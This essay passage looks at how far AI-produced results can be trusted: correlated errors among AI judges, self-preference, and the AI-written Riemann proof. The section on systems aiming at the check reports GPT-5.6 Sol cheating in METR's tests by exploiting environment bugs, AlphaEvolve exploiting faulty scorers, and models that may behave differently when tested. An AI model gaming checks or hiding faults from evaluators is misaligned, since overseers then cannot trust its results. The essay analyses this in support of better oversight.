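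A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's score of 90.5%.

Researchers describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. A panel of n judges then carries roughly as much evidence as

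n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent judges. On one set of questions, all nine agreed on 319 items and were right about 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. Human annotators were worth between four and six independent judges, so people share mistakes too,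 but apparently fewer.

Even the best models tend to make mistakes together. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one test, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more varied judges helps less if they are often wrong. When five weaker models joined a panel of six strong ones, the independent evidence doubled, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, but the panel's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the first three models reached 93.3%.

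In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models' failures tended to be less similar to those of other models. Even so, voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement it would have if their failures had been independent, and only 24% if one model had written all five. Changing the prompt made little difference. The failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest the program had to handle, where a second check would be especially useful.

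Asking the same model again can be even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), five votes from one small model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1–0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Someone who gets the same forecast for 2056 from all three models has learnt only a little more than they would have from one.

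Agreement between models is still worth having, but it can't expose an error they all make. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes four of 198 chemistry and physics questions on which every model gave the same wrong answer. In each case, they all relied on the same convention or rule of thumb.

### Models that judge their own work

A model that checks its own answer is likely to still have any misconception that produced it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all the answers without knowing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 positions. Answer quality alone can't explain this difference, because the comparison is between rankings of the same answers.

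This may have little to do with models recognising their own work. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how judges treated their own wrong answers and equally wrong answers from other models. On average, the judges' uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Ansari's measure doesn't separate these explanations, because a model may write down a mistaken belief and later approve of it because it still holds that belief.

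A model shouldn't be the only judge of its own work, but using a different model as the judge only partly solves the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### When a system aims at the check

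The check in the example caught 80% of wrong results, but it may catch fewer from a system that is trying to pass. *Gaming the check* means passing it without doing what its designers meant it to measure. AlphaEvolve did this when it found high-scoring answers that exploited faults in its scoring programs.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task disallowed, as cheating. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same software.

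| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest could be too high, because undetected cheating still counts as success, or too low, because the model might still have completed some of the tasks if it had not cheated.

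Gaming can undo most of the benefit of a check. Suppose the system in the example gets better at producing wrong results that pass, so the first check catches only 20 of the 100. The check then accepts 80 wrong results out of 935, or 8.6%, barely better than the 10% with no check. This can happen without the system intending it. If people train the system to pass the check, or keep only the attempts that pass, they will favour the kinds of error that the check misses.

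A past error rate is also a poor guide to a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it. Even a thousand clean tests would show only how the system behaves in tests, and running more would not help. A restaurant inspector who always announces visits has the same problem.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured because the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. But METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because those models might have learnt to evade detection. A fall in the number of detected faults isn't enough to tell whether a model has improved or has become better at hiding its faults.

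The best protection is a check that works regardless of the system's goals. Cole's two factors multiply to 2⁶⁷ − 1 even if the person who supplied them is dishonest. When no such check exists, people can inspect a random sample of the system's real work as well as its test results, though this helps only if the system can't predict which work they will inspect.

### Choosing the checks and counting the failures

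A second check should differ in kind from the first, even if it catches fewer errors overall. In the example, a second check that caught only 60% of the wrong results but shared no weakness with the first would leave 8 wrong results among 820, or 1.0%, compared with 1.5% for the one that caught 80% but shared a weakness. Lean checkers will all accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so after running one or two of them, it's more useful to have a person read the theorem statement than to run another.

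The checker should also be as simple as possible. Knight and Leveson note that adding redundant parts can make a system less reliable, because there are more parts to fail. People also have a realistic chance of finding the faults in a program of a few hundred lines before an AI system exploits them. A language model can judge a much wider range of work, but nobody can inspect it as thoroughly.

People should decide how to combine the checks before they see the results. Suppose someone runs a second check only when the first rejects a result, and accepts the result if either check passes it. Even if the checks are independent, 36 of the roughly 934 accepted results will be wrong, or 3.9%, which is worse than with one check. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of trusted examples before applying it to new ones. Scoring rules should also be chosen in advance.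 METR already had a standard rule for cheating, but someone who chose a rule after seeing the table could report either 11 hours or 270, whichever suited them.

The number of failed attempts affects how many of the published successes are wrong, as with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. If 900 of the 1,000 results in the example were wrong instead of 100, the same check would accept 180 wrong results and 95 right ones, so 65% of the accepted results would be wrong, up from 2.3%.

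Repeated attempts at one problem raise the chance of a false positive, just as testing many outcomes in a drug trial does. If someone submits ten wrong answers, each with an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 89%.

Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that OpenAI announced its ten mathematical results without saying how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve. He put the cost of each success at under $2,000, which doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on all its attempts.

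Because the ten results have formal proofs, people can check each theorem without knowing about the failures. They would still need the number of failures to estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem. Sutherland has requested a list of unsolved problems for the 722 manuscripts. It would also help to know how many attempts the model made at each problem and how many answers reviewers rejected.

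## Using a result that no one understands

When a theorem has passed checks like those on the Riemann proof, people can start using it before anyone can explain why it is true. How much they can do with it depends on whether they need only the theorem or also the reasoning behind it.

In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out what the Riemann hypothesis would imply about the number of primes up to x. A standard formula called the logarithmic integral estimates that number. If the hypothesis is true and x is at least 2,657, the estimate is off by less than

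√x · ln x / 8π

There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes up to 10²⁰, and the limit on the error is about 1.8 × 10¹⁰, or less than one part in 100 million. Anyone who needs this limit can now use it unconditionally without reading Alpöge's code.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what follows from the hypothesis. The hypothesis used to be the doubtful part of such a paper, but a mistake is now more likely in the rest of the argument, which only a referee or two may have checked, so a careful reader should look there. Root.cz reports that people have already used computers to confirm some of the consequences for prime numbers.

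Building on the method is harder than building on the theorem. Mathematicians often prove a new theorem by adapting an old proof, and for that they need to know which step uses which assumption. Few people, if any, can do this with the Riemann proof yet. But AI systems are already building on the proof, and Axiom has announced a provisional extension of the method.

A lecturer can teach the statement and its consequences, but can say little to a student who asks why the zeros lie on a line. Lecturers already use the classification of finite simple groups without proving it, but they can send a curious student to someone who knows part of the proof.

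The theorem is less useful in practice than its fame suggests. Encryption programs need large primes, and in 1976 Gary Miller published a test for primes that is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. With a limit that Eric Bach proved later, the test has to try about a million numbers to certify a prime of 1,024 binary digits. Programs normally try a few dozen random numbers instead. If they try 40, a number that isn't prime has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of passing, so engineers have little reason to switch to Miller's test.

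### Whether a computer check gives knowledge

Philosophers argued about a similar case after Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko wrote that mathematicians expect a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it and be convinced. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the proof. He concluded that people know the theorem partly through an experiment, and that accepting it changes what counts as a proof.

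Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

The Riemann proof is a more extreme case than the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken could at least explain why checking their list of patterns was enough, whereas a computer checked all of the Riemann proof. But nobody has to take Claude's word for the proof the way Simon's colleagues have to take his. The comparison with Simon would fit much better if an AI company announced that a theorem was true and kept the proof secret.

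The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof. That seems right, at least about correctness. Confidence in the Riemann proof depends on physical facts, such as whether the processors worked, but so does confidence in a refereed proof, since the referee may have been tired. The computer's check can also be repeated exactly on a different machine, which isn't possible with a referee's.

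John Hardwig asked in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) how anyone can know something when other people hold the evidence. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. He argued that either people can know things on evidence that only others have, or the group knows the result and no individual does. He thought it was often more rational to trust experts than to think for oneself.

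In Hardwig's example, somebody understands each part, so a physicist who doubts a measurement can ask the colleague who made it. Mathematicians who rely on the Riemann proof also depend on experts, but these are experts on the definition of the zeta function and on proof checkers. They can say whether the theorem is true, but there may be nobody who can say whether the argument would still work with a weaker assumption.

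Paul Humphreys's *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter for judging it. The process is *essentially* opaque if someone with their abilities could never know them all.

The first version of the Riemann proof would take most of a career to read, and the shortest about five weeks. Both are opaque to almost everyone today, but not essentially opaque, because people can read every line. The calculations inside Claude that produced the proof may be essentially opaque. This doesn't affect the theorem, because people can run the checkers without following those calculations. It would matter much more for a forecast or a policy recommendation, where people have no separate checker and might want to know how the system reached its answer.

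### Relying on things we can't explain

Most people already depend on theorems, drugs and instruments that they can't check. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Refusing to use anything unexplained would have done a lot of harm, and it would be odd to hold a theorem to a stricter standard than a medicine.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people shouldn't use the Riemann hypothesis yet, but a weaker general defence of relying on AI. Despite aspirin's long record of use, doctors only linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill children, around 1980. Understanding how a drug works can help people predict where it will fail, and trials in adults may provide little evidence about its effects on children.

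A theorem holds in every case that meets its conditions. Schoenfeld's limit holds for every x from 2,657 up, so it can't unexpectedly fail for some group of larger numbers. Using a result without understanding it is therefore less risky in mathematics than almost anywhere else, and the success of the Riemann proof is not a good reason to accept an unexplained drug or safety plan.

### What an explanation adds

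William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the right question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems. He believed people were uneasy about the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand it, and that their unease had little to do with whether it was true. A list of cases that a computer had worked through didn't help them understand it.

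According to Klowden and Tao, readers who can follow a proof learn which steps are crucial, which are routine, and how the argument might extend to other problems. A clear strategy also makes a proof more robust, because if one wrong sign invalidates a long calculation, somebody can probably fix it. Klowden and Tao worry that an AI system trained only for formal correctness will write "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but from which readers learn very little.

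Checking a result also used to require understanding it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) recounts how Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012. The proof was more than 500 pages long and used so many new definitions that almost no mathematicians could follow it. Years later, two mathematicians translated large parts of it into familiar terms and reported a gap that one of them called unfixable. Mochizuki answered that they had not understood his work.

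A formal proof could settle a dispute like that even if no one understood the argument. The Riemann proof was checked first, and people are now trying to find the explanation.

Mathematicians disagree about how much has been lost. International Business Times reports that James Maynard said he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the announcement historic. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that he expects AI to bring forward scientific breakthroughs researchers had thought were decades away, but also worries about keeping such systems safe.

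Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician and author, doesn't think the proof is mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph for helicopters but not for mountaineering. The comparison works if the purpose of mathematics is for people to work out proofs themselves, but someone who wants to use Schoenfeld's limit only needs the Riemann hypothesis to be proved.

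Klowden and Tao expect machine checking to benefit people who care about ideas. Mathematicians have been wary of publishing guesses, numerical evidence and loose arguments, partly because such work has often been poor. If programs check the proofs, people may be able to use these looser kinds of reasoning more safely.

### Making the Riemann proof readable

IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. Automorphic forms are highly symmetric functions, and they are central to the argument.

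According to Business Standard, he also said he had released only code because he didn't want a "slop writeup" attached to such a famous problem and didn't think he could write anything readable himself. This is a reasonable answer to Brian Conrad's criticism that he shouldn't have released a proof he didn't fully understand. A polished explanation that no one had checked would have been more likely to mislead people than code they could test.

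Alpöge predicted in his letter, which thezvi quotes, that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". The 76,000-line version showed that he was right about its length. Shorter code is easier to search and test, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that it still isn't an argument written for mathematicians to study.

Michael Rubinstein has been working on such an argument with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Root.cz reports that he explains the central reasoning in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes to elliptic curves, which come from cubic equations, and to theta functions, which are sums with unusual symmetries. One main idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by something large but can't be large themselves.

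A simple example shows why that is useful. If a whole number is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999, it must be 0. The Riemann proof needs a much more elaborate version of this conflict between divisibility and size, which gives estimates involving the exponent 1/2. Schoenfeld's limit has the same exponent, since √x is x to the power 1/2.

This gives a number theorist some idea of what to look for, but Rubinstein's draft is still incomplete. The two fuller accounts, from the rh-lean-roadmap project and from Bartosz Naskręcki, are each more than 1,000 pages long, but readers can follow them step by step and compare them with the checked code. Most number theorists would probably get more from a complete account of 100 or 200 pages. International Business Times reports that, as of December, no journal had published a complete readable version of any length.

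AI systems helped write all three accounts, so readers still have to be careful. They can confirm that an intermediate result appears in the Lean code, but Lean can't check an explanation of why the result matters. The mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript and its code are a reason to compare the two line by line wherever further work will rely on an explanation.

There may be a lot to find. Terence Tao said in a March 2026 interview, quoted by Understanding AI, that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seems to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Rubinstein's account suggests such a connection, though nobody can yet say how useful it will be elsewhere.

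### Knowing more or having more

AI could extend human research by helping people understand more, or by producing results that people use but don't understand. The number of theorems could grow either way, so counting them doesn't show which is happening.

There is some evidence for the first. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked people who formalise mathematics to check a proof of his, because nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that after half a year they found it correct. Scholze wrote that he did not understand why his argument worked until he followed the formalisation, which showed him that the argument turned a difficult geometric problem into an easier one about whole numbers. But people wrote that formalisation by hand, and they had to understand each step to do so.

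The board game Go is a closer comparison, because Go programs choose strong moves without explaining them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that the players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings, but the players also tried more new moves, which suggests that people can learn from a system that gives no reasons.

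A Go player plays hundreds of games a year and can see within an hour whether a new move worked. Nobody can practise on the Riemann proof that way. The mathematicians who found cubes in AlphaEvolve's card-shuffling code also had an easier task, since they started from five lines of code.

The other outcome, in which results go unexplained, needs no special effort. A company can release hundreds of results in a day, and a second AI system can build on them the next day. Klowden and Tao warn of a flood of papers that are new and correct but don't build anyone's intuition. If nobody explains the important results, people will have more theorems but understand a smaller share of them. They may still understand more mathematics in total than they do today.

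### The Clay prize

In *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute says of the Navier–Stokes equations that a proof is worth having because it provides "not only certitude, but also understanding". So far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has provided only certitude.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a solution be generally accepted, but doesn't explicitly require that anyone understand it. The institute may judge acceptance by the papers, conferences and awards that a solution attracts. After the two-year wait, it can appoint a committee of three or more people, including at least two experts in the area.

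The publication requirement may be the first obstacle. The outlet normally has to use referees who are experts in the problem's field, which here means number theorists rather than specialists in proof checkers. A folder of Lean files doesn't meet that condition. But the institute can relax it if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, so it could find a way to consider a formal proof.

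On 22 November, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. A day later, MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* gave its status as "Active". Bridson has since told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that the institute hasn't decided what to do.

If a journal published a full account of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in January 2027, the Clay Mathematics Institute couldn't consider it for the prize before January 2029. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010, after several teams had written out the details. Someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis shouldn't wait for the prize, because the delay is mostly about acceptance and credit.

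### Credit and responsibility

The rules allow the institute to give the prize to one person or divide it among several solvers. They don't specify how much of the work a person has to do. The institute must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may include the author of those insights in the award.

According to thezvi, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an announcement by OpenAI about a related determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. If an AI system found that result and the proof depends crucially on it, the institute would have to decide who the result's author is. It could also decide that it can't settle the attribution and award nothing.

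Klowden and Tao note that the person who deserves credit for an insight may not be the one who should answer for an error. An AI model may draw on the work of thousands of people whom no one cites. They also write that the stigma against AI writing leads some researchers to hide that they used AI. Readers then lack information that would help them decide what to check.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. A human author has to take that responsibility.

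This rule assumes that the author understands the paper. Alpöge can vouch for the theorem he claimed and the files he released, both of which others have confirmed, but not yet for every idea in the argument. A journal could ask authors to state separately who answers for the formal statement, the code and the written explanation. A reader who found a mistake in the explanation would then know whom to ask, and wouldn't have to wonder whether the theorem still held.

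Readers also need somewhere to look up what people have checked. The Archive of Formal Proofs has served this purpose for Isabelle proofs since 2004. Editors review each submission, and maintainers keep the proofs working as the software changes. A similar record for AI-written results could list the exact statement, the axioms, the checkers that accepted the proof and the parts that a person has read.

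A careless record could mislead later searches. Tao helped organise an effort to post the results of AI literature searches on a website of open mathematical problems. Klowden and Tao report that later searches treated those posts as authoritative, which made it harder to find papers that the first search had missed. A registry should therefore clearly separate "a checker accepted this" from "an AI search found nothing".

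### Who will judge results in twenty years

Many of the people who will have to judge difficult results in 2046 are students now. Students learn to do research partly by solving problems that are new but not too hard, and AI systems can now solve many of these cheaply.

Klowden and Tao say that many students already turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework, and get answers without developing the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17% worse than them on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely removed the harm, so how students use AI seems to matter a great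 deal.

Trained people may lose skills too. A 2025 study looked at doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. When they worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they began using it. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

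Neither study is about research mathematics, and nobody can have twenty years of evidence yet, so the rest is argument. Proof checkers make the skill of finding a bad step in a long proof less important, but people will still have to notice that a formal statement is trivial, that a definition lets in too much or that a result isn't new. So far, the people who notice such things have mostly been specialists who worked on similar problems themselves.

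Some of these specialists would be hard to replace. Spektrum reports that some areas of mathematics have fewer than a dozen researchers. If careers last 40 years and researchers' ages are evenly spread, an area that trained nobody for 20 years would lose half its experts, and everyone left would be in the second half of their career.

Students may also avoid a field that seems finished. Thurston described this happening in the 1970s, when he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Mathematicians began advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", although he thought many interesting questions remained. In his later work he spent more time explaining his methods, and many more people joined in. An AI system that proves theorems faster than people can absorb them could drive people away from a field in the same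 way.

Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, expects people to keep solving problems for the same reason they keep dancing and writing poetry, The Week reports. He is probably right that they will want to. Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster, asks how anyone will justify paying for a university department if AI can advance knowledge faster and more cheaply. Her worry is harder to answer, because learning to judge a research proof takes years and few people can afford to do that as a hobby.

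Universities could pay students to explain machine-written proofs. Rubinstein's draft rests on thirteen hypotheses that still need readable proofs, and a student who wrote one would have to learn much of the mathematics around it. Nobody knows whether this would teach as much as solving an open problem. A department could begin to find out by assigning some students one kind of project and some the other, then asking all of them to find the mistakes in an unfamiliar proof.
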